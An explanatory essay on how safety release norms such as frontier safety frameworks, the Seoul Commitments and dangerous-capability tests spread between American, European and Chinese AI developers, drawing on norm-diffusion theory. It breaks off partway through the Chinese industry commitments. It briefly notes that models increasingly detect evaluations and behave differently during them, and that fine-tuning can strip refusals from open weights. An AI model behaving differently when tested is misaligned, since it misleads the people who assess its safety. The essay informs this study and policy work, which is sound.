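# How safety release norms spread between AI developers in rival jurisdictions

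## What are safety release norms, and where did they begin?

A safety release norm is a shared expectation about what a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) should do for safety before releasing a model, or as a condition of releasing it. These norms mostly concern "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because these models are the most likely to help someone attack a power grid's computers or make a pathogen. Developers in the United States, Europe and China have adopted practices that look similar. They sign promises about severe risks, test for dangerous abilities, and sometimes hold a model back. This similarity needs explaining because the US and Chinese governments treat AI as a contest with each other.

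A norm is behaviour that other people in the field expect of a developer and think right. They hold it against a developer that falls short, even though no court enforces the norm. Most AI companies announce a new model with a chart of test scores, but this is only a habit, because nobody would accuse a company of wrongdoing for leaving the chart out. A company policy is a rule that one firm writes for itself and can change at any time, while a state enforces a law through courts and penalties. One firm's policy becomes a norm when outsiders start to expect the same of its competitors, and legislators can then turn the norm into law, as California and the European Union have begun to do with safety frameworks.

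One way to detect a norm is to see how people react when it is broken. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the institute access, according to a Politico story recounted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. No law required them to, but journalists treated the lapse as news and raised it with the British government, which suggests that an expectation already existed, though evidently a weak one.

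### Promises, tests and release decisions

A developer may adopt another developer's written promise, testing practice or release decision without adopting the other two.

A promise is the easiest kind of norm to adopt, and also the easiest to study because anyone can compare two public texts. The main form is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what limits it sets and what it will do when a model reaches them.

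A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. The company ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked whether it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory questions. Such tests require specialists and time, and a company can keep the results to itself.

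The release decision changes what people can do with a model. A developer may withhold the model, open it only to vetted users, or weaken a particular ability before releasing it. Moonshot AI of Beijing weakened the hacking skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Outsiders can see these decisions, but often not the reasons for them. A company that delays a model may be worried about misuse, or short of computers to run it on.

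### Open weights and hosted services

How a company releases a model matters as much as whether it does. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that turn an input into an output. With a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. With open weights, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, describes a wider range of options, from models that no outsider can use to models whose training data and code are also public. The important step for safety is the release of the weights.

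A host can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and repair a flaw for every user at once. Nobody can do this for a downloaded copy. Users can strip out its refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take copies down, which stops many casual abusers, but a determined one will find the file elsewhere. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Open models also have real benefits. Researchers can inspect them, and people who could never afford to train a model can adapt one to a neglected language or run it on private data without sharing that data.

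Two companies could copy the same norm of "appropriate safeguards" and have to do quite different work, depending on whether they host their models or release the weights. Many of the safeguards in Western frameworks, such as user vetting, real-time monitoring and gradual widening of access, depend on the developer hosting the model. A developer of open weights has to do nearly all its safety work before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report one result in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also reduce useful ability. The developer can also fine-tune the model for harm to see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that the altered versions still fell below its "High" danger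 threshold.

### The developers

Among the Western companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) offer their strongest models as hosted services. Meta became known in the field for its open-weight Llama models, and Mistral, a Paris start-up, also publishes weights.

In China, DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that matched a leading OpenAI model on several tests. The e-commerce group Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, called Zhipu until 2025, makes GLM. MiniMax is a smaller start-up. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, develop models alongside much larger consumer businesses. Open weights are far more common among leading Chinese developers than among leading American ones.

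In late 2026, American companies still lead Chinese ones by months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, although the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap closer to two. These comparisons exclude models the companies have not released. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. A norm is presumably harder to maintain among dozens of firms than among three.

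### From GPT-2 to the first frameworks

The practice of withholding a language model for safety reasons dates back to at least February 2019, when OpenAI released only a small version of its text generator, GPT-2, out of concern that people might use the full version to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November of that year. The decision applied only to GPT-2. OpenAI had not published a rule beforehand about what findings would stop a release, and nothing obliged other developers to do the same.

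In July 2023, the White House obtained joint voluntary commitments to safe, secure and transparent development from seven American companies. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies kept such early promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-made content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

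In September 2023, Anthropic published the first full safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, following an idea METR had proposed earlier that year. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, patterned on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and requires stricter protection at each higher level. In version 2.2, for instance, one threshold for stronger protection is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

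OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The frameworks use different terms. OpenAI now distinguishes "High" capability, which would widen an existing route to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which would open a new one. Google DeepMind identifies the foreseeable paths from a model to a catastrophe, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to take one of them.

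All three rely on a capability threshold. A developer may go ahead if the model's abilities are below the threshold, or if they are above it and adequate safeguards are in place. Developers could instead limit risk itself, for example by setting a maximum yearly probability of mass deaths. The practical reason for using capabilities, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (June 2024), is that they are easier to evaluate than risk. An evaluator can give a model a hacking problem and see whether it succeeds. To estimate the risk, the evaluator would also have to know who will want to misuse the model and how well everyone else can defend themselves. The drawback of measuring only capabilities is that a threshold can be set too high or too low without anyone noticing.

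### The Seoul Commitments

Up to this point, only three companies had frameworks, two of them American and the third a London-based arm of Google. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

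The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to give examples of what would cross them. People in the field often call these thresholds red lines. The signatories also agreed to say in advance how they would keep a model within the thresholds and what they would do if it reached them. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard would reduce the risk enough. Further clauses cover internal responsibility, outside testing by "red teams" who attack a model to find its faults, and public reporting.

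Each company sets its own red lines, though, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government. It may omit details from its public reports if they would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but it then shares those details with trusted actors. This probably made it easier for companies on both sides of a political divide to sign, since none had to open its files to a rival's government. It also makes it hard for companies to check each other's compliance.

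The definition of "frontier AI" leaves another gap. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a developer seven months behind the leaders has no frontier model and therefore no obligations, whatever its model can do. This reading would exempt most Chinese developers for most of the period since the commitments were made. It also defeats the commitments' purpose, because a model that can help someone make a bioweapon is still dangerous after another developer builds a stronger one.

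The 16 first signatories were:

- from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from Canada and Europe: Cohere and Mistral AI
- from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates: Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- from China: Zhipu

Zhipu was thus the only Chinese frontier developer on the list. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, describes it as third in market share among Chinese suppliers of language models to businesses. The organisers had approached other Chinese firms before the summit, and Singer does not think that their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. The Chinese government had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks six months earlier. At Seoul, however, it did not join the 27 countries and the EU in agreeing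 a ministerial statement on shared risk thresholds, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

Other Chinese developers followed Zhipu in making commitments. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance issued a domestic set, with DeepSeek among the signatories. On 7 February 2025, days before the French summit, the British government added four names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to 20 signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

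### What the frameworks have in common

By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework. None of the twelve was Chinese, but the companies that had not published were not all Chinese either. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists Mistral and Inflection AI, along with Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, as having signed but not yet published.

Bengio and colleagues compared the same twelve documents. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models. Several developers added sections on manipulation or on models that pursue aims of their own. The operative part is usually what the field calls an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model can give novices meaningful help with a weapon of mass destruction, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor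 use in real time. Under Meta's version, the company will not release a model at "High" risk and will stop developing one at "Critical" risk.

METR broke the twelve documents into nine elements and counted how many contained each.

| Element | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | To protect the weights against theft | 11 |
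| Deployment safeguards | To limit misuse of a model in service | 12 |
| Halting deployment | To stop a release if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | To stop building a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not understate ability | 7 |
| Timing of tests | To fix when and how often to evaluate | 9 |
| Accountability | To arrange internal and outside oversight | 12 |
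| Updates | To revise the framework over time | 12 |

All twelve developers say they will guard against misuse, arrange some oversight and revise the document later. Fewer make promises that could keep a product from being released. Four name no condition for halting development, and five do not commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Without that commitment, the thresholds are much less effective, because a weak test will tend to make a model look safe.

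The counts are of written frameworks, and it is harder to establish whether developers follow them. There is some evidence that developers act on their if-then commitments. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. But Bengio and colleagues also find that there are still few outside checks on compliance and no standard audit, and that most frameworks lack the numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. The tests have also become less reliable, because models more often detect them and behave differently during them. Since then some Western developers have loosened their frameworks, so a later adopter may be copying a framework that is still changing.

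### Why a rival's adoption matters

Suppose an American company finds that its new model is very good at hacking and offers it only to vetted customers. That deals with the danger from its own model, but if a competitor then publishes the weights of an equally capable one, people can use it without being vetted. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. On that estimate, restraint by the leading developers alone delays the danger by about half a year. The delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing their software, but it doesn't prevent the danger.

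National borders do little to contain this. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee wants the United States to build its own alternative and likens the models to Huawei's network equipment, so its account of Chinese motives is advocacy. It also gives a plainer reason for the models' wide use: they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

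A rival's conduct can also change what a careful developer sees as its obligations. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By that measure, a competitor's dangerous model makes the developer's own next model look safer, which gives the developer a reason to drop a safeguard it would otherwise have kept. Bengio and colleagues warn that even if each release adds an acceptable amount of risk, the total may reach a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

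## How do norms spread between rivals, and how can one mechanism be told from another?

Political scientists developed their theories of how norms spread mostly by studying states. They wanted to know why country after country gave women the vote, gave up landmines or sold its state-owned companies, often soon after its neighbours did. The theories need some changes before they fit AI developers, but they supply a list of possible causes and some ways to tell them apart.

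### The norm life cycle

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm life cycle with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. People support the norm for different reasons at each stage.

A norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about how others ought to behave, persuade the first adopters. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very hard to explain what motivates most norm entrepreneurs without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and it helps if they can tie the new norm to an accepted one. The ban on chemical weapons, for example,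 drew strength from an older prohibition on poison. Anthropic made a similar link when it borrowed from biosafety rules.

A norm's emergence ends at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted it. In past cases this has rarely happened before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. By 1930, more than eighty years after the first American women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, twenty states had given women the vote, roughly a third of those then existing. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Every country that gave women the vote before 1930 did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after that countries did so without any such pressure.

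Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France both produced landmines, so their support for a ban in 1997 probably counted for more than support from a country with no mines to give up. Other states matter for their moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without the agreement of every critical state, as the landmine ban did even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

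During the cascade, states that already follow the norm press others to join through praise, criticism and sometimes material rewards or sanctions. A government may give in because it wants legitimacy, including among citizens who compare it with governments abroad. It may also want to show that it belongs to a group, or its leaders may want others to think well of them. A government can have any of these motives without believing that the norm does any good. By the third stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit and no longer debate it. Professional training helps bring this about, since doctors, soldiers and economists learn values along with skills.

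Many norms never reach the tipping point. A powerful temperance campaign failed although many of its organisers also worked for women's suffrage or against slavery. One proposed explanation is that norms spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. Safety release norms fit the first condition better than the second, because they concern mass deaths but a long chain of events separates a missing evaluation from anyone's death.

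### When the adopters are companies

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states and mentioned only in a footnote that activists sometimes pressure companies directly, as they did over McDonald's clamshell sandwich containers. Several things change when the adopters are companies.

First, it is unclear what the critical mass is a share of. People roughly agree on how many states there are, but not on which AI developers to count. Well over a third of the signatories of the Seoul Commitments have published a framework, but the share is much smaller among all developers, including the dozens in China. Depending on which group one uses, the norm has either passed the tipping point or remained far from it.

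The idea of a critical adopter is more useful and more worrying. The landmine ban protects people in the countries that observe it, even though the United States stayed out. A norm against releasing dangerous open weights doesn't protect the countries that observe it in this way, because anyone can download a model that a single holdout publishes. Every developer able to build such a model is therefore a critical adopter.

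Companies are also subject to governments, so a developer may publish a framework because it expects a law to require one soon. From outside, this looks like voluntary acceptance of a norm. Companies compete for the same customers as well, so a developer that spends two months on tests may lose the market to a competitor, whereas a country loses little to its neighbours by letting women vote.

The motives that lead states to join a norm cascade have equivalents for companies. A government needs the support of its citizens, and a company needs the support of customers, investors, employees and officials, any of whom can withdraw it. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that feel insecure about their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly, and they cite research that uses this to explain why Japan was more open to refugee norms than Germany. If the same holds for companies, developers seeking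 recognition abroad should sign international promises sooner than those that already have it.

### Mechanisms of diffusion

The life cycle describes the order of events, but several causes could produce that order. In their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say diffusion occurs when earlier choices elsewhere systematically affect a government's decision. Their null hypothesis is that each government decided on its own, for domestic reasons. They distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion and propose a test for each.

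Coercion means that a powerful actor changes a weaker one's incentives through force, money or control of information. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify the powerful actor, establish that it favoured the policy, and find how it applied pressure. If the International Monetary Fund coerced countries, for instance, those that depended most on its loans should have been more likely to adopt the policies it recommended.

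Under competition, a government adopts a policy because its rivals for trade or investment have gained an edge from it. The pressure comes from peers, so researchers should look at what a country's direct competitors did, not just at how open its economy is. One study found that developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their main competitors had signed. A shared region, language or colonial past made no difference.

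Learning means that new evidence changes someone's beliefs. Simmons and colleagues explain the ideal case with Bayes' rule, which determines how much evidence should shift a belief. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance, or odds of one to four, that models like its own could seriously help a novice make a pathogen. A competitor then publishes a test result that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by four makes them even, so the developer now puts the chance at one in two. That may be enough to justify safeguards that previously seemed excessive.

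Emulation means copying a practice because respected peers or experts treat it as proper, without being able to tell whether it works. Learning does not easily explain why governments accused of abusing human rights have signed human rights treaties. A researcher can look for emulation by checking whether shared professional networks or culture affect adoption after accounting for the other three mechanisms.

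In practice, the boundary between learning and emulation is blurred. Nobody can study all the evidence, so people look to well-known successes and to the experience of those they already talk to. Another of the studies found that rich countries cut public employment after seeing evidence that cuts helped growth, but heavily discounted evidence that large public sectors helped it. These countries did learn from evidence, but the prevailing economic ideas determined which evidence they accepted.

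Sociologists had already asked a similar question about organisations. DiMaggio and Powell argue in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000) that organisations in the same field grow alike through coercive, mimetic and normative pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when goals are vague or the technology is poorly understood. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same standards from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell leave out competition because they thought the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main driver of bureaucracy.

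These ideas can be sorted under the four explanations for the spread of safety release norms.

*Emulation* covers both mimetic and normative pressure. AI safety meets the conditions for emulation unusually well, because nobody is sure how to measure the danger and researchers on both sides of the Pacific read the same papers. The main alternative mechanism is learning.

*Regulation* is a form of coercion, but it comes mostly from each developer's own government, which is not the source Simmons and colleagues had in mind. Neither Washington nor Beijing can order the other's developers to test their models. This can hide diffusion between the governments themselves. If Chinese and American developers run similar tests because their laws are similar, one government's officials may still have borrowed from the other's.

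*Market access* corresponds to competition. It includes what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because the European market is so large.

*Reputation* is not listed separately on either list, although it appears in the life cycle as the desire for legitimacy and esteem. It is easy to confuse with emulation, but the two lead developers to copy different things. A developer that copies a peer's practice because it believes the practice is correct should also copy the parts outsiders can't see, such as how testers try to draw out a model's full abilities. If it cares only about its reputation, it has no reason to go beyond what outsiders will notice.

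### Localisation and decoupling

Developers may also rework a norm instead of adopting it unchanged or refusing it. Acharya argues in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) that most contests over foreign norms end in localisation, in which local people drop the parts of a norm that do not fit their existing beliefs and institutions and connect the rest to something familiar.

His main cases come from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In the early 1990s it faced a proposal for a regional security body based on the European idea of "common security". Its members reworked the idea as "cooperative security", began formal security talks among themselves and put ASEAN at the centre of the new body. Later in the decade, some members proposed "flexible engagement", which would have let governments comment on each other's internal problems. The proposal conflicted with ASEAN's founding norm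 of non-interference and led to only a few weak policy instruments.

Acharya infers that localisation is likely when existing norms are strong but seem inadequate to a new problem. The foreign norm must be divisible, so that people can keep its core and drop the rest. It also needs "insider proponents", credible local advocates who are not seen as agents of a foreign power. This last condition is especially important between rivals. During the Cold War, Soviet supporters of "non-provocative defence" (arming a country in ways that do not threaten its neighbours) presented it as a revival of a defensive tradition in Soviet history, partly to avoid seeming to borrow from the West.

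The Soviet case shows why an idea's origin shouldn't be judged by its vocabulary. Someone who compared only the official texts might have concluded that the idea originated in the Soviet Union. Similarly, a Chinese framework could cite Chinese standards throughout but take its structure from a Western framework, or an American company could present a foreign idea as its own.

Localisation may also explain why developers keep some parts of a norm and drop others. Sharing code and models is already a norm among many AI researchers. A company committed to open weights can add dangerous-capability evaluations before release and still publish its weights. It would probably drop user vetting and real-time monitoring, because these would require it to stop publishing them.

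A developer can also accept a norm in full and do little to follow it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, call this decoupling. Organisations gain legitimacy and resources by adopting the structures that society considers proper, whether or not these help with the work. When such a structure conflicts with practical demands, managers keep it on paper and let staff work as they need to. They also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. Organisations in one industry can therefore have similar formal structures and differ widely in what they do.

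Decoupling is easiest where outsiders cannot judge the product. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but can't as easily establish that a school has failed to educate a graduate. A model's safety is also hard for outsiders to judge. A user can tell within minutes whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer properly tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

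Failing to keep a promise need not involve bad faith. Simmons and colleagues cite a study of international labour treaties in which many countries ratified treaties promising welfare rights, but only the developed countries then spent more on welfare. The others lacked the money. A small developer may sincerely promise biological testing and then find that it cannot hire anyone qualified to do it.

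Localisation and decoupling can both produce a gap between a Western framework and a Chinese developer's conduct. Telling them apart requires comparing that conduct with the developer's own written commitments. A developer that has localised the norm follows its altered version, whereas one that has decoupled does not do what it promised.

### A threshold model with ten developers

Even if every developer's motives were known, it would be hard to predict how many would adopt a norm. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed why with a model of riots that applies to any yes-or-no decision in which people watch each other. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In each round, everyone whose threshold has been met joins in, and this continues until nobody else's threshold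 is met.

If ten developers have thresholds from 0 to 9 for publishing a safety framework, one at each number, the developer with threshold 0 publishes unprompted. The developer with threshold 1 then publishes because one other has, the developer with threshold 2 publishes because two others have, and so on until all ten have published.

If a slightly more cautious legal department raised one developer's threshold from 1 to 2, the first developer would still publish, but every other developer would need at least two examples, so adoption would stop there. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of adopters would fall from ten to one.

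The two groups are almost identical, except that the second has a gap in the chain. A journalist would probably still describe the first as a responsible industry and the second as nine reckless companies and one cautious one, which is the kind of inference Granovetter warned against. If few Chinese developers have published frameworks, it doesn't follow that the typical Chinese developer cares less about safety than the typical American one. Luck also plays a part. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 people were drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, at most one person would riot in over half of them.

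He also let some people count for more than others, for example by giving a friend's action twice the weight of a stranger's. Rivalry can be modeled the same way. Suppose five of the ten developers are American, with thresholds of 0 to 4, and five are Chinese, with thresholds of 5 to 9, and each developer gives a foreign rival's action half the weight of a compatriot's. The Americans all adopt the norm, one after another. Those five adoptions count as only two and a half to the Chinese developers, whose lowest threshold is 5, so none of them adopts it.

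The norm can still cross if one Chinese developer is receptive enough. Suppose the Chinese thresholds are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The five American adoptions together count as two and a half, which is enough for the developer with threshold 2. Its adoption counts in full at home and raises the total to three and a half, which brings in the developer with threshold 3, and so on until all five have adopted. If the most receptive developer had a threshold of 3 instead of 2, none of them would adopt. On this model, the first adopter in the rival country matters far more than the later ones, because its compatriots can then follow a domestic developer instead of a rival. This is close to Acharya's point about insider proponents.

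### A simple adoption rule

A threshold summarises costs and benefits, and it helps to write these out. A developer adopts a practice when

R + P + M > C + L

where R is the gain in reputation, P the expected penalties it avoids, M the value of the customers or markets it gains, C the cost of doing the work, and L the value of the lead it loses by releasing later or with fewer features. P is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a severe law that nobody enforces adds very little.

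Some of these terms depend on what other developers do. As more developers adopt the norm, a holdout looks worse, so R rises. L falls because competitors that run the same tests lose the same time. Formal models of an AI race concentrate on L.

Suppose R is half a unit for each other developer that has adopted, P is 1, M is 3, C is 4, and L is 6 units minus one for each other adopter. With no other adopters, the benefits are 4 and the costs are 10, so the developer declines. With four, both sides equal 6. With five, the benefits are 6.5 and the costs are 5, so the developer's threshold is five. If a new law then raises P from 1 to 4, the threshold drops to three. A law can therefore lead developers it does not apply to to adopt, by increasing the number of other adopters.

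The rule covers reputation, regulation and market access, but it treats emulation and learning less well. Evidence that a model is dangerous can change a developer's estimate of the penalties or the damage to its reputation if something goes wrong. It can also matter to people who simply do not want to cause harm, and the rule has no term for that motive. The omission is serious for the first adopter, which has nobody to follow and may lose the most by adopting the norm. Developers that emulate others may not weigh gains and losses at all. Finnemore and Sikkink write that people guided by a norm may ask what they are supposed to do in a situation rather than how to get what they want.

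### How norms decay

The life cycle has no stage for decline, but norms do weaken and disappear. In a 2012 paper on international norms that had disappeared, the political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued that violations can spread when nobody is willing and able to punish them.

The threshold model shows how this could happen. Granovetter mentions a "reverse bandwagon", in which some people's departure leads others to leave. In the first group of ten, every developer adopted. If the developer with threshold 0 then abandons its framework, the developer with threshold 9 sees only eight others and leaves too. The developer with threshold 8 then sees seven and leaves, and so on until nobody is left. If the developer with threshold 9 had left first, nobody would have followed. The most committed developer can therefore do the most damage by changing its mind, even though it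 has no more market power than the rest.

A norm can survive being broken. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as evidence that it recognised the norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a model without testing it and argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous still accepts that dangerous models need tests. The norm is weaker if the developer says such tests are pointless, and perhaps weakest if nobody asks for an explanation.

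### What each mechanism predicts

If the mechanisms differ, they should leave different evidence. The table's predictions are inferred from the theories and describe tendencies. The last column shows what should happen once the original pressure is gone, for instance because a law lapses or a respected peer drops the practice.

| Mechanism | Timing | Wording | Who adopts first | Audience addressed | When the pressure is lifted |
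|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | After a respected peer adopts, even without new evidence | Close to the peer's, including details that suit the adopter poorly | Developers with close professional ties to the peer | Other developers and researchers | Continues from habit, or changes when the peer's version does |
| Learning | After new evidence appears | Refers to the evidence, with measures fitted to the developer's own models | Developers whose models the evidence concerns most | Technical staff and specialists | Continues until better evidence contradicts it |
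| Reputation | Around summits, scandals and public criticism | Broad promises that are easy to quote | Developers with insecure standing or a large public profile | Press, public, foreign officials and possible recruits | The text remains but the work behind it shrinks |
| Regulation | Bunched before legal deadlines | Follows the terms of the home country's law | Companies that the regulator watches most closely | Home regulators | Falls back to whatever the law still requires |
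| Market access | Before entry into a market, or after a competitor wins customers there | Follows the terms of foreign buyers or regulators | Developers with the most to gain from sales abroad | Customers and foreign regulators | Ends when the company leaves the market or buyers stop asking |
| Common shock | Soon after the event, in several countries at once | Same subject, different terms | Developers most exposed to the event | Whoever is alarmed | Fades as the event recedes |

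Timing is the easiest of these to observe and probably the least informative. Simmons and colleagues show that privatisation, financial openness and democracy all spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. But the studies that follow trace different policies to different mechanisms, so an S-shaped curve does not identify the cause.

Shared wording is better evidence of copying, especially when the detail is arbitrary. Two developers that both test for biological weapons may each have noticed the same danger. If both also divide risk into the same number of levels and define one of them with the same odd phrase, copying is much more likely. Even then, the phrase doesn't show why someone copied it. For example, a lawyer may have taken it from a competitor's document to satisfy a regulator.

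The final column provides the strongest test, because one cause changes while others may stay the same. If a developer keeps running expensive evaluations after its government stops requiring them, regulation cannot be the whole explanation. However, such natural experiments are rare, and a developer may continue only because it expects the requirement to return.

### Why attribution is hard

A common shock is an event that affects many developers at once. Suppose a new model turns out to find serious software flaws on its own, and within a month five developers in the United States and China restrict their models' hacking abilities. All five had seen the new model and may have drawn the same conclusion separately. If so, only news of the model spread between them, even though the other four would seem to have followed the first developer's example.

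Finding a shock does not rule out diffusion either. Simmons and colleagues point out that governments facing the same shock still look at one another when deciding how to respond. The event may explain why five developers acted in the same month, while imitation may explain why they all chose to limit their models' hacking abilities rather than vet their users. One way to separate the two is to compare developers that are equally exposed to the event but have different ties to the first mover. If those with close ties respond sooner and more similarly, they are probably not reacting to the event alone.

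This kind of comparison needs many cases, and few exist. Researchers on the spread of democracy or privatisation have well over a hundred countries and several decades to compare, so they can hold some causes constant while they examine others. Perhaps twenty developers matter for safety release norms, and the first framework dates only from September 2023. With so few cases, a theory can easily be right by chance. Three developers can adopt a practice in six possible orders, for example, so a worthless theory would predict the order correctly one time in six.

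The possible causes also tend to occur together. A developer that sells abroad is likely to be well known abroad, to employ people who know their foreign counterparts, and to attract its own government's attention, so all four explanations predict that it will adopt a norm early. And since a national law usually takes effect for every major developer in a country on the same day, comparing Chinese developers with American ones cannot separate the law's effect from other differences between the two countries.

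Researchers who cannot rely on statistics can trace individual decisions. They can ask what a developer knew on a given date, whose documents its staff had read, which officials or customers had made demands, and what it did that outsiders were not meant to see. The first Chinese developer to adopt a Western practice may have had different reasons from the fifth, just as the countries that extended suffrage early acted under pressure from their own citizens and later ones followed an international example.

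## What have Chinese developers promised in writing, and how much of it follows Western texts?

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), or AIIA Commitments. The signatories include most of the country's leading developers of language models: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI did not sign. The other signatories were Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

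The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, runs its secretariat. Singer thinks this backing gives the promises particular weight. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups drafted an earlier pledge that became a foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the signatories had some reason to see the new one as a preview of regulation. Similarly, the American companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

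The Chinese signatories made six undertakings:

1. To name a leader and a specialised team for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", take appropriate precautions with open-source releases, and manage risk from development through deployment.
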